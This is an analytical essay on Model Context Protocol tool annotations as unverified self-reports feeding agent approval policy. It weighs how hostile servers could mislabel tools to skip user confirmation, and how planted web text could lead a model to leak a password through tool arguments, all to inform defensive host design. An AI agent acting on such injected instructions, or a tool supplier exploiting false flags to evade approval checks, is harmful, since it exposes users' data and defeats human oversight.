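# Self-reported capability flags in agent-tool protocols as inputs to access and approval policy

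## Agent tools, the flags they declare, and the decisions that use them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text. A model on its own can only generate text, so it reads a calendar, queries a database or deletes a file by calling a tool, which is a function in another program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that gives applications and tools a common set of messages, so an application from one company can discover and use tools from another.

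With each tool, the supplier may send a few true-or-false statements about the tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Such a statement is a flag (MCP calls it a tool annotation or hint). Applications can use flags to decide which tool calls run immediately and which wait for a person's approval. The protocol doesn't check that flags are true, so application designers have to decide how much to rely on a supplier's unverified statements about its own tool.

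### How an agent calls a tool

The user works in a host application, or host, such as a chat window or a code editor with a built-in assistant. The host runs the model and forwards the model's requests to a server, which is a program that offers tools and can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. A component of the host, called the client, exchanges messages with the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) places some duties on "hosts" and others on "clients", but since the client is part of the host, whoever builds the host is responsible for both.

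The exchange begins when the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. The host adds these definitions to the model's input. If the user then asks the agent to clear out some old drafts, the model produces a short structured text with the tool name `delete_file` and one argument, the path of a draft. The file is still unchanged at this point. The host can forward the request, refuse it or ask the user, and the rules by which it chooses are its approval policy. If the host forwards the request, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the name and argument, and the server runs its code and returns a result, perhaps a line of text confirming the deletion. The host passes that result to the model, which goes on to the next draft.

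The server sends the flags in the first of these exchanges, inside the tool list, so the host has them before the model chooses a tool or names a file. The flags can also be a little old, because hosts may store a tool list and reuse it for as long as the server permits under the July 2026 revision, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls the largest since launch. One example in the official Model Context Protocol schema reference permits reuse for five minutes, and another permits it for an hour.

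The protocol's designers expected a person to be involved when the host decides how to handle a tool call. The 2025 overview tells hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. The official Model Context Protocol page on tools is less strict, stating that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call and that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. (In capitals, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason.) Read strictly, the overview does not allow a host to skip confirmation because of a flag. A host that skips confirmations is presumably relying on the less strict text, or on consent that the user gave in advance to a whole class of calls. The overview also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles at the protocol level, so enforcement is up to each host.

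### What the server writes

A definition for the file-deleting tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "title": "Delete a file",
  "description": "Deletes one file from the project folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
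    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The server supplies the entire definition. The `description` helps the model decide when to use the tool. The `inputSchema` specifies the form of the arguments, here a single string named `path`. The `annotations` object holds the four flags, with values taken from the pattern for a delete tool in the documentation of Nuxt, a web development framework. The documentation's reason for the third value is that deleting twice is the same as deleting once.

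A host can check the model's arguments against a tool's `inputSchema` before sending them. If the server has also supplied an `outputSchema`, which describes the form of the tool's results, the host can check the results against that. But the traffic between client and server contains nothing the host can check the flags against. If the server's author changed `"readOnlyHint": false` to `true`, the definition would still be valid, and the code behind it would still delete the file.

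### The four flags and their defaults

The schema reference gives each flag a meaning and a default, which is the value that applies when the server leaves the flag out.

| Flag | What the value `true` claims | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool leaves its environment unmodified | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (`false` claims that it only adds) | `true` |
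| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does (`false` claims a closed domain, such as a memory store) | `true` |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is `false`, since a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything or repeat a change. Declaring `readOnlyHint` as `true` is therefore enough to make `destructiveHint` irrelevant.

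A tool with no flags therefore counts as one that modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches into the outside world. Under this pessimistic default, the host should assume the riskiest value for any missing flag, so a value that departs from the default is a claim that the tool is safer than the host would otherwise assume. In the definition of `delete_file`, `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint` depart from their defaults, while the other two flags repeat what the host should assume anyway.

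The word "should" matters there because the defaults are stated in the documentation and not sent in the messages. The Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for the official Python library, shows an absent flag as `None`, which leaves later code to supply the default. This is easy to get wrong because Python treats `None` as false in a simple test. A host that only checked whether `destructive_hint` was true would treat an unlabelled tool as harmless, which is the opposite of what the default prescribes.

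The flags arrived in MCP revision 2025-03-26, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list includes them among the major additions. Revision 2026-07-28 reworked much of the protocol but did not change the flags. The Python data types generated from its schema have the same four flags, the same defaults and the same warning about trust. Nearly a year after the flags arrived, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running MCP in production. None of the five had added a flag to the July 2026 schema.

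The specification's warning appears in two places. The official tools page says that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The schema reference adds that every annotation is a hint with no guarantee of accuracy, and that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. Under the specification's own convention, only words in capitals are binding, so the lower-case "should" makes the statement about tool use decisions strictly advice, while the requirement to consider annotations untrusted is binding. Even so, a host that allows a call because an unknown server labelled the tool read-only clearly goes against the intent of the warning.

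The rule was a compromise among designers who disagreed about whether an untrusted flag had any use. It does not define its key term, "trusted," so each host decides which servers qualify.

### Decisions a flag could feed

The blog post gives an example of host behaviour for each flag. According to the project, the flags are most commonly used for confirmation prompts. If a trusted server declares `readOnlyHint: true`, the host may skip the confirmation and run the call immediately. If a tool is marked `destructiveHint: true`, the host may show a warning. In the post's example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent picks `delete_file`, and the host lists the files to be deleted in a dialog before the call runs. The host makes both decisions before the call, and both affect what the user sees.

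The host decides whether to retry a call after something has gone wrong. Suppose it forwards a deletion and the connection drops before the result arrives. The host cannot tell whether the server deleted the file or never received the request. If the tool declares `idempotentHint: true`, the host can send the call again, because deleting the same file twice does no further harm. Resending a call to a tool that transfers money might pay the bill twice.

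`openWorldHint` matters mostly for how a host treats the tool's output. A web search can return a page on which a stranger has planted instructions to the model, such as to forward the user's email, and models cannot reliably tell such text from the user's instructions. When the hint indicates that a tool draws on outside content, the host can inspect the output before the model reads it, or require approval for more of the calls that follow. The blog post notes that the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment and may be anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network. It recommends treating whatever counts as external for the tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

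Finally, a host can refuse the call. An organisation may run a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to each request without needing a person present. One of the post's sample rules blocks open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. A flag is one of several inputs to the engine, and according to the post, it can be useful without being perfectly trustworthy, provided that the engine checks it against other signals.

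### A statement, two proofs, a limit and a record

People call a tool "safe" or "verified" for very different reasons, as the tool `delete_file` illustrates. Suppose a user has installed the server that provides it on a laptop to clear drafts out of one project folder, and the laptop also holds the family photographs.

The flags and the description are a self-report, meaning a statement about a component's behaviour that comes from the component or its author. According to the description, the tool affects one file in the project folder. According to the flags, the change is destructive and nothing outside is involved. This may well be accurate, and the host has it in a convenient form before the first call. But an author can send a false statement as easily as a true one, and the host can't tell them apart when they arrive.

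A software publisher can help users verify who made a tool by attaching a digital signature to the server's package. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature ties the package to that key, and so to the publisher if the user knows whose key it is. MCP's tool definition has no field for a signature. A response may carry the server's name and version, but the schema reference describes these as self-reported and unverified, and advises clients not to rely on them for security decisions. Proof of authorship therefore has to come from outside the tool definition. Even with that proof, a `delete_file` tool from a well-known publisher can have a bug that removes the whole folder.

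A user can also check that the software is unaltered, usually with a cryptographic hash. This is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives, for all practical purposes, a different number. If the hash of the package on the laptop matches the one the publisher announced, nobody has tampered with the package on the way. The hash would still match if the publisher's own release contained the folder-removing bug. If the user had connected to a remote server instead of installing one, the laptop would have no package to hash.

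A limit on what a tool can do works without any judgment about how the tool behaves. The user or the host can run the server in a sandbox, where the operating system lets a program touch only certain files, and give it access only to the project folder. If the sandbox is sound, an attempt to delete a photograph elsewhere fails, whether it was caused by a bug, a malicious author or a wrong path from the model. The blog post makes the same distinction for data theft, saying that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or sandboxing, "not a boolean hint". Within the project folder, though, the sandbox gives a finished manuscript no more protection than an old draft.

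The last item is a record of what the tool did. The tools page recommends that clients log tool usage for audit, but a log of MCP messages holds only the calls that the client sent and the replies that the server returned. A reply such as "Deleted draft-3.txt" is another statement from the server, and it would read the same if the tool had also deleted a photograph. Independent observation means evidence that does not come from the tool's own statements, such as the operating system's log of deleted files or a comparison of the disk before and after the call. This evidence can expose a false flag only after the photograph is gone, but the host can use it to decide how to handle the next call.

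## What each flag claims, tested on hard cases

To label a tool, a server's author has to reduce the tool's behaviour to four true-or-false values. This is easy for `delete_file` but harder for many other tools. The schema reference defines each flag in a sentence or two and leaves words such as "environment" and "destructive" open to interpretation, so two careful, honest authors can label the same tool differently. A host can't tell from the flags which interpretation the author used.

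### Read-only

The Model Context Protocol schema reference requires that a read-only tool "does not modify its environment." Taken literally, this rules out almost every running program. A search tool may write each query to a log, and a document reader may increase a view counter that colleagues can see. The protocol's documentation for the official C# library does allow a read-only tool to consume computational resources. That seems to cover processor time and perhaps the log entry, but not obviously the counter.

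A charge to the user is a harder side effect to dismiss. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, a tool that runs a query on the BigQuery data service and charges it to the user's project. Even a query that only reads data can add to the bill. A tool author might call that read-only because the data is unchanged, or refuse to because the user's money is part of the environment. Repeating the query may add another charge, but `idempotentHint`, the flag for repeated effects, has no meaning when `readOnlyHint` is true. An author who chooses "read-only" therefore has no flag for declaring the cost.

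OpenAI reviews tools before listing them in ChatGPT's directory, and its published definitions of "read-only" are stricter. Its *Reference* for developers limits the label to tools that retrieve or compute information and don't "create, update, delete, or send data outside of ChatGPT". The guidelines in its *Plugins* also require read-only tools to have no side effects and be safe to retry.

Developers still find the label hard to apply. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, ManuelDario reported a fifth rejection. The reviewers had written that one or more flags did not appear to match the tool's behaviour, but they didn't name the tool. ManuelDario asked about `get-checkout-link`, which "creates or retrieves" a payment provider's checkout session for the user's chosen plan. The tool doesn't place an order, charge the user or change their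 account data. Mark G. replied recommending `readOnlyHint: true`, saying that the tool creates and changes no data. But if no session exists yet, the tool creates one, which leaves the provider with a new record. The thread ends without a decision on a new submission, so nobody outside the review knows which flag the reviewers objected to.

Another developer with the same rejection message went the other way. Hyunje_kim, in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, suspected a tool that creates a session on the company's own backend. The team had declared it read-only and now planned to change the value to `false`, because the tool creates state and isn't safe to retry. On OpenAI's written definition this is the better reading, and Mark G.'s advice is probably wrong for any call that creates a checkout session instead of finding one. (A correct flag might not get the checkout tool listed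 anyway, since OpenAI's guidelines of August 2026 separately forbid links to a checkout page for a subscription plan.)

### Changing nothing and disclosing nothing

A web search tool sends the user's query to a search company, even when the query names a rare disease or a firm that the user's employer hopes to buy. `readOnlyHint: true` is still accurate by the schema's definition, because the tool has modified nothing.

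OpenAI tries to cover disclosure in its definition by excluding tools that send data outside ChatGPT. Read literally, the exclusion is too broad, because every call sends its arguments to the developer's server, so any tool that accepts an argument would fail. OpenAI's examples are posting messages, sending emails and uploading files, which suggests that it means deliberate transmission. But a query string can carry the same content as an email. An agent that has read a web page with planted instructions may put a password into the search box, and the search tool will send it to the developer's server.

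A host that skips confirmation for every read-only tool still protects the user's data from damage, but not from exposure. `openWorldHint` helps somewhat because it still applies when `readOnlyHint` is true, and a search tool should declare both. But it combines two dangers, bringing hostile text in and letting private data out. MCPBlog (2026), an independent site about the protocol, describes a proposal to separate these by adding an `egressHint` for tools that can transmit data outside the system. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) traces the idea to a discussion in the specification's repository, which also includes a proposal for a `sensitiveHint` for tools that access private data. The July 2026 schema includes neither hint.

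### Destructive and irreversible

A developer can set `destructiveHint` to `false` for a tool that creates calendar entries, which only adds data, but not for one that wipes a disk. The right value is less clear for a tool that overwrites a document in a system that keeps every earlier version, because a reader sees the old text replaced but the system has only added a version. It is also unclear for a tool that moves a file to the trash, because the file is gone from its folder but the user can still restore it.

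Published explanations of `destructiveHint` differ on these cases. Anthropic applies the flag to tools that can modify or delete data, and OpenAI to tools that may delete or overwrite user data. The developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, sorts tools into read-only, "mutating but recoverable" and destructive, and gives the recoverable ones `destructiveHint: false`. StackOne, a vendor of connectors to business software, computes the flag from effects that the connector's author declares, so `delete` makes a tool destructive and `write` does not. Suppose a tool corrects a customer's phone number and the system keeps the old one in its history. The tool would be destructive under Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording but not under gyorgy's, and StackOne's result would depend on whether the author declared the correction as a `write`.

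Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two separate properties: whether a tool removes or replaces something, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only adds | Create a calendar entry | Send an email |
| Removes or replaces | Move a file to the trash | Delete a file permanently |

Sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox and deletes nothing, so `destructiveHint: false` is correct under the schema's definition, even though the sender can't take the message back. A host that followed the definition exactly would warn users before moving something to the trash but not before sending an email, and most users would want the reverse. The `reversibleHint` that MCPBlog describes would separately record whether an action can be undone. Its value could be hard to know in advance, because the same storage service may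 keep old versions for one customer and not for another.

### Idempotent

A tool can declare `idempotentHint: true` if repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. A tool that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees qualifies, but one that raises the temperature by one degree doesn't, because each call raises it again. The flag describes a call's effects, not its response, so `delete_file` can declare it even if a second call returns an error because the file is gone.

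Repetition is harder to judge when the user might want it. For example, a payment tool might take a recipient and an amount. On Monday the user asks the agent to send Ana 50 euros for lunch, and on Tuesday asks for the same again. The second call has the same arguments as the first, but so would a retry of Monday's payment after a dropped connection. If the tool pays every time, the flag has to be `false`. If the server discards duplicates to make the flag `true`, Ana doesn't receive Tuesday's payment.

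Payment services commonly handle this with an idempotency key, a unique string that the caller attaches to each intended payment. The service treats requests with the same key as one payment and a request with a new key as a new payment. The MCP flag comes with no such key. Each request has an identifier, but a retry is a new message with a new identifier. A tool's author can make the flag true by adding a key to the tool's arguments, because "the same arguments" then includes the key. This works when the host resends the call unchanged, but if the model writes the call again and generates a new key, the payment can go through twice.

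A delayed retry can cause trouble even with a simple tool. Suppose `delete_file` removes `draft.txt`, the reply gets lost, and the user creates a new `draft.txt` before the host tries again. The retry deletes the new file. Labelling the tool idempotent is correct under the definition, but a host can rely on that label only if nothing else changes the file between the two attempts.

### Open-world

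Most business tools fall somewhere between the schema reference's two examples for `openWorldHint`, a web search and a memory store. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* gives all of the company's tools the value `true` because they reach Outreach's backend. For a tool with a nearly identical arrangement, Hyunje_kim planned to declare `false` because all its writes stay within its own company's backend.

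Replies on OpenAI's forum gave conflicting tests for the open-world flag. Someone writing as part of the review effort agreed with Hyunje_kim that the flag "isn't super well-defined" and suggested asking whether the tool has effects that someone other than the current user can see. Posting a Slack message would count, but updating the user's own daily digest would not. After a first reply from Mark G., ManuelDario set the flag to `true` on every tool and asked whether connecting to an external API was what counted. Mark G. said it was and gave a much broader test, under which any connection outside the local sandbox counts. On GitHub, omgitsads proposed the flag in *Add open world hints for tools* for tools that return content written by users, so that a host could warn that the content may be untrustworthy.

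Applied to two ordinary tools, the three tests never give the same pair of answers.

| Test for `openWorldHint: true` | Search the team's wiki | Post to a Slack channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool connects to something outside the local sandbox | `true` | `true` |
| Someone other than the user can see the effects | `false` | `true` |
| The tool returns content that users wrote | `true` | `false` |

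Even with one agreed test, the right value could depend on where the server runs. The wiki is a remote system to an engineer who installs the wiki server on a laptop, but internal to a company that runs the same server inside its own network. The author chooses the value once, when writing the code, and can't know which boundary a particular user cares about. The person who sets up the host is better placed to know. The network boundary may also be the wrong one for spotting planted instructions, since an internal wiki can contain text that an employee pasted from a customer's email.

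### A tool that runs any SQL statement

The tools discussed so far do roughly the same thing on every call, but some tools do whatever their arguments specify. For example, a hypothetical `run_sql` tool takes a single string containing a SQL database statement and executes it. Its correct flags depend on the statement.

| Statement | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
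| `SELECT name FROM customers` | `true` | not applicable | not applicable |
| `INSERT INTO notes VALUES ('Call Ana')` | `false` | `false` | `false` |
| `UPDATE prices SET amount = 10 WHERE id = 7` | `false` | `true` | `true` |
| `UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 50 WHERE id = 7` | `false` | `true` | `false` |
| `DROP TABLE customers` | `false` | `true` | `true` |

The host receives the flags before the model has written any statement, so one set of values has to cover every row of the table. The only set that does is not read-only, destructive and not idempotent, and those are also the defaults. An honest author who labels `run_sql` for the worst case therefore gives the host no more information on these three points than leaving the flags unset would.

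Suppose an agent sends 100 statements to a database through one tool, and 95 of them only read data. If the tool's author correctly flags it as destructive, a host that asks before every destructive call will interrupt the user 100 times, 95 of them unnecessarily. If the author instead flags it as read-only because it usually is, the host will run all 100 statements without asking, including the five that change the database.

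StackOne's published example contains a tool of this kind, `run_query`, whose declared effect is `execute`. Under the company's stated rules, a tool is read-only when all its effects are reads or searches and destructive when any effect is a deletion, so `run_query` would be neither. The example also sets `idempotentHint` to `true` by hand. If the queries can include the `balance - 50` statement above, that value is wrong, and so is any claim that the tool isn't destructive. If the connector accepts only queries that read, the only error is that the tool isn't labelled read-only, which is too cautious.

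A host that approved every statement beginning with `SELECT` would approve some that change data. In the PostgreSQL database, `SELECT nextval('invoice_number')` advances a counter, and a `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows. The server is better placed to check which functions exist and what they do.

### Splitting the tool or asking again for each call

An author can avoid the problem by offering separate tools. gyorgy recommends one tool per action, which keeps each fixed flag true on every call but requires a few more definitions. The large directories encourage similar habits. Anthropic's review checklist covers how an author splits tools, and OpenAI's *Define tools* asks developers to identify the reads, writes and external actions behind each use case before grouping them into tools.

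For SQL, the author might offer `query_sql` for reading and `change_sql` for everything else, but the separate names make no difference if both tools accept any string. For `readOnlyHint: true` to be accurate on `query_sql`, the server has to make that tool reject statements that write, most reliably by connecting it to the database through an account without write permission.

Splitting suits a tool with a few distinct actions. It is less practical when the effect depends on a detail of the arguments or on the state of the system, as with a save command that creates a file if the name is free and overwrites one if it isn't. In *SEP-1862*, a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed that the host ask the server again once the arguments are known. Morrow's example is `manage_files`, which can read or delete, so the server must always flag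 it as destructive.

Under the proposal, the host sends a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server returns a full tool definition with flags for that call. For `manage_files` with the action `read`, the server would return `readOnlyHint: true`, and the host could skip the approval dialog. The flags in the tool list would still describe the worst case, for hosts that don't support the request or don't need it because they wouldn't ask the user anyway.

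The first version returned only the flags. Morrow widened it to the whole tool definition after a reviewer warned against a separate preliminary request for every kind of information. The wider version could later carry a cost estimate or the permissions a call needs, though the proposal defers both. Connor Peet of Microsoft pointed out in review that the wider version could also return a different `inputSchema`, in which case the arguments the host has just sent may no longer be valid.

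Even a polished version would have two limits. The answer still comes from the server, and as gyorgy points out, a server that lies in the tool list can lie just as easily in reply to `tools/resolve`. The request also sends the arguments to the server before the user has approved anything. That is harmless if the concern is a deleted file, but if the arguments contain a secret, the server already has it by the time the host learns that it should have asked the user.

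SEP-1862 became a draft in February 2026, after it found a sponsor. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets the agenda for the group that studies new flags, lists it as a draft and treats the broader question of flags that change between calls as open. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals has entries from as late as October 2026, but not SEP-1862. Tool authors who need accurate flags on ordinary hosts today have to split their tools.

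### A hint or a contract

The Model Context Protocol blog suggests asking whether a proposed flag is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful when some servers get it wrong. A contract is useful only if it is true, and the blog assigns contracts to the parts of a system that can enforce them, such as the authorization layer or the runtime. The tool's display title is clearly a hint, because a wrong title would at worst put a bad label on the screen.

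How much the accuracy of the four behavioural flags matters depends on how the host uses them. A host that uses `readOnlyHint` to group tools in a menu loses little when a label is wrong. A host that relies on the flag to run calls without asking the user, and has no other safeguard, treats it as a guarantee. OpenAI's reference describes the flags as affecting only how ChatGPT frames a call to the user, but its plugin guidelines call for accurate labels so that clients can enforce approvals and confirmations.

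A contract also needs terms that both parties interpret the same way, and the flags don't have them. An author accused of setting `openWorldHint` incorrectly could usually find a published definition under which the setting was correct. If a host needs `run_sql` to be strictly read-only, the server can connect through a database account without permission to write or to call functions that write. The database will then refuse `DROP TABLE customers` regardless of what the author meant by "environment".

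## When an unverified claim can change a decision

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that added the flags to MCP, according to MCPBlog. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but he wondered how a client could use a flag it knew was "not trustable". Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, though he was most concerned about the flags that describe behaviour.

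The Model Context Protocol blog quotes both men. The compromise that followed leaves each host to assess a server, which doesn't help a host with no information about the server. Spahr-Summers's question remains open for such a host, and the *Tool Annotations Charter* still lists the relation between annotations and trust as unresolved.

### The argument for ignoring the flag

Call a server hostile if whoever controls it wants to harm the user. The argument for Hosmer's position then has three assumptions and two conclusions:

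1. A false flag costs its author no more than a true one (assumption).
2. A hostile server gains by claiming that its tools are safe (assumption).
3. Hostile servers will therefore make the same claim as honest servers with safe tools, and a host can't use the claim to tell them apart.
4. An approval policy has to hold against hostile servers (assumption).
5. The claim must therefore not remove a check.

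Anyone who wants a host to run a call because an unknown server labelled the tool read-only has to reject at least one of the assumptions, and each is open to a reasonable objection.

### What a lie costs

The protocol doesn't penalize lying, because a tool definition with a false flag is still valid. Outside the protocol, a company that sells a "read-only" connector may lose its customers, or face a claim for damages, if the connector deletes their records. A directory can also reject an app for a wrong label. OpenAI rejected apps from ManuelDario and Hyunje_kim over their flags, though both seem to have labelled their tools in good faith.

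The risk of a penalty deters an author from setting a false flag only if someone is likely enough to notice it and trace it to the author, and the penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain. Suppose an author can steal data worth 1,000 euros, the penalty is 10,000 euros and the chance of discovery is 5%. The expected penalty is 500 euros, so lying is still profitable. An author who publishes under a throwaway account risks even less, since they can lose only the account.

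An attacker can also exploit someone else's reputation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a security team that audits and approves a server. Weeks later an attacker breaks into the server and rewrites the description of its `read_file` tool to include instructions for sending data out. The honest operator's reputation suffers instead of the attacker's.

In another scenario from the catalogue, a server loads its core code from an outside network, and the attacker replaces that code after approval. The attacker doesn't need to write a false flag, because the `readOnlyHint: true` that was accurate at the audit stays in the tool list. MCP gives the client no built-in way to notice that the code has changed.

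Reputation and contracts are therefore a good objection when the host can identify the vendor and hold it to account, at least until someone breaks into the vendor's server. The objection is weak when a user has just found the server on the internet.

### What a lie gains

A false "read-only" flag helps a hostile server only if the host skips a check because of it and that check would have hindered the attack. A confirmation dialog often wouldn't have hindered it. Suppose a hostile server offers a tool called `get_weather` that also copies files from the laptop. The dialog shows the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the user approves. The attacker wrote the tool's name, title and description, so the user is relying on the attacker's account of what the tool does.

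A misleading title does little harm in a menu, but in an approval dialog it can lead someone to allow a call they would otherwise have refused. This is one reason to favour Hosmer's strictness about titles.

The approval dialog is more useful when the user can see the danger in the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. If planted text on a web page has led the model to put a password into the city field of `get_weather`, an attentive user can spot it and refuse the call. If the host skips the dialog because the tool is labeled "read-only", nobody checks the city field on that call or any later one.

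The assumption still holds, but how much an attacker gains from a false flag depends on the attack. It helps a good deal in stealing data through a call's arguments, but adds little when a server runs malicious code under a harmless-sounding name, because the user would probably have approved the call anyway.

### Free messages and credible ones

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced an economic model of cheap talk, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk if its content doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff.

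Sobel and Crawford looked for equilibria, in which neither party could do better by changing its behaviour alone. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and, in effect, reports only which range contains the true fact. For example, an adviser who wants a client to invest slightly more than is good for the client might credibly report that prospects are "poor" or "good". The client would have no reason to believe an exact forecast, because the adviser would always inflate it.

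A message becomes less informative as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge (*Cheap Talk*, New Palgrave economics dictionary, 2018). In the extreme case, where the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, messages carry no information in any equilibrium (Wolitzky, *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes, 2024). A hostile server fits this case because whoever controls it wants the host to run the call whatever the tool does.

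An honest author of `delete_file` may well prefer the host to ask first, because a user who loses a document will complain to the author. Honest authors' flags can therefore be useful even though setting them takes no effort. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such claims can be credible, though they don't generally lead to good outcomes. But the host receives flags from both honest and hostile authors. A flag can distinguish honest authors' safe tools from their dangerous ones, even if it can't distinguish a hostile server from an honest one with a safe tool. Whether that helps the host depends on the mix of honest and hostile authors.

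Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling describes how a difference in cost can make a claim credible. In the model, education costs unproductive workers more than productive ones, so employers can rely on a degree because an unproductive worker wouldn't find it worth getting. A directory that charged every author 100 euros per tool wouldn't make flags more credible, since liars and honest authors would pay the same fee. A 100-euro deposit that an author forfeits for a false flag would cost liars more, provided somebody checks the flags.

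In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can stay silent about a product but can't make false statements about it. Suppose products come in four grades and buyers at first assume that a silent seller's product is average. Sellers of the top grade will disclose it because their product is better than average. This lowers the average among silent sellers, so sellers of the next grade disclose too, and this continues until only sellers of the lowest grade have nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers can then safely assume that any silent seller's product is of the lowest grade.

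MCP's pessimistic default treats silence this way, but the protocol lacks the other half of the model. A developer of the worst kind of tool can declare the same flags as a developer of the best kind. The default therefore gives liars and developers of safe tools the same reason to declare those flags.

### A threshold for skipping the prompt

The remaining assumption is that a policy has to hold against hostile servers, which seems stricter than how most people behave. Hostile servers may be rare, and every needless question takes the user's time and attention. A host willing to accept some risk for fewer interruptions could weigh the harm hostile servers might do against the burden of those questions.

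Let *c* be the cost of asking the user once and *L* the loss if a harmful call runs. Skipping the prompt on a tool flagged as safe costs *L* multiplied by the probability of harm given the flag. The host should skip only if

P(harm | "safe" flag) × *L* < *c*, or equivalently P(harm | "safe" flag) < *c* / *L*.

Suppose a harmful call costs as much as 50 prompts. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. Suppose also that 20% of tools are harmful, and that authors declare 5% of the harmful tools and 90% of the harmless ones safe. Without the flag, the probability of harm is 20% and the host should ask. With the flag, it is

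(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4%.

This is below 2%, so the host should skip the prompt. The flag is useful even though one in 20 harmful tools carries a false one.

Now suppose that 1% of servers are hostile, that all their tools are harmful, and that they always claim safety. The other 99% behave as before. The probability becomes

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.73) = 0.0199 / 0.7327 ≈ 2.7%.

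This is above 2%, so the host should ask the user. Hostile servers are only 1% of the total, but they supply half of the harmful tools that carry a "safe" flag. The table gives the total burden, measured in prompts, of 1,000 calls spread evenly over the tools, assuming the user stops every harmful call when asked.

| Policy | No hostile servers | 1% hostile servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about every call | 1,000 | 1,000 |
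| Skip the prompt if the flag claims safety | 770 | 1,262 |

With these numbers, the decision changes when about 0.47% of servers are hostile, or one in 214. The host would need to estimate that small share accurately to know which column it is in. The threshold falls if a deliberate attack does more damage than an accident. If a hostile call does ten times as much damage as an honest mistake, asking becomes the better choice when about one server in 2,200 is hostile.

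The result depends just as much on how users respond to the prompt. If they approve a hostile `get_weather` as readily as an honest one, asking doesn't prevent the loss. In the example with 1% hostile servers, asking is worthwhile only if users refuse at least 48% of the hostile calls. Below that rate, the host should skip the prompt, but the flag would be no more credible, and a host worried about hostile servers would need some protection other than a dialog.

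Real flags may also be less informative than the ones in the example. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired tools from the official MCP registry with 25 open-source applications. They calculated what would happen if every application asked for approval unless a tool's flags declared it read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairs with a destructive tool, a "safe" flag would let the call run without approval.

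The same rule would greatly increase needless prompts. Some tools that an automated filter had marked as possibly destructive turned out not to be. Users would have to answer a prompt in 82.6% of the pairs with one of these tools, compared with 32.5% under the applications' current defaults. A "safe" flag would prevent a prompt in only about 17% of these pairs.

Replacing the invented rates of 5% and 90% with 5.4% and 17% raises the probability of harm given a "safe" flag to about 7%, so the host should ask even if every server is honest. This figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary mix of tools, because the filter selected tools that looked dangerous and left out plain searches and lookups, which authors can label more confidently. Yao and colleagues assume that all servers are honest, so their results can't provide the share of hostile servers, which the decision depends on.

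The rarity of hostile servers is also a weak objection because their share depends partly on the policy. Attackers gain little from a false flag while most hosts ignore flags. If popular hosts began to run every tool labelled read-only without asking, the same false flag would work against all their users, and more attackers would have reason to publish one. A measurement of the hostile share made before a host adopted the policy could soon be out of date.

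The assumption is therefore too strong if it means that no risk is acceptable. A host protecting a folder of backed-up drafts can reasonably accept a few wrong deletions to get fewer prompts. But if one loss is as bad as 10,000 prompts, as it might be for the only copy of a manuscript, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and even the 1.4% from entirely honest servers is far too high.

### The evil bit and the asymmetry

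*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) was published as a joke on 1 April 2003 in the series of documents that contains the internet's technical standards. It proposed using a spare bit in each internet packet's header to declare whether the packet had evil intent. Attack programs must set the bit to 1, while harmless packets carry a 0. Firewalls must drop incoming packets with a 1 and must not drop packets with a 0.

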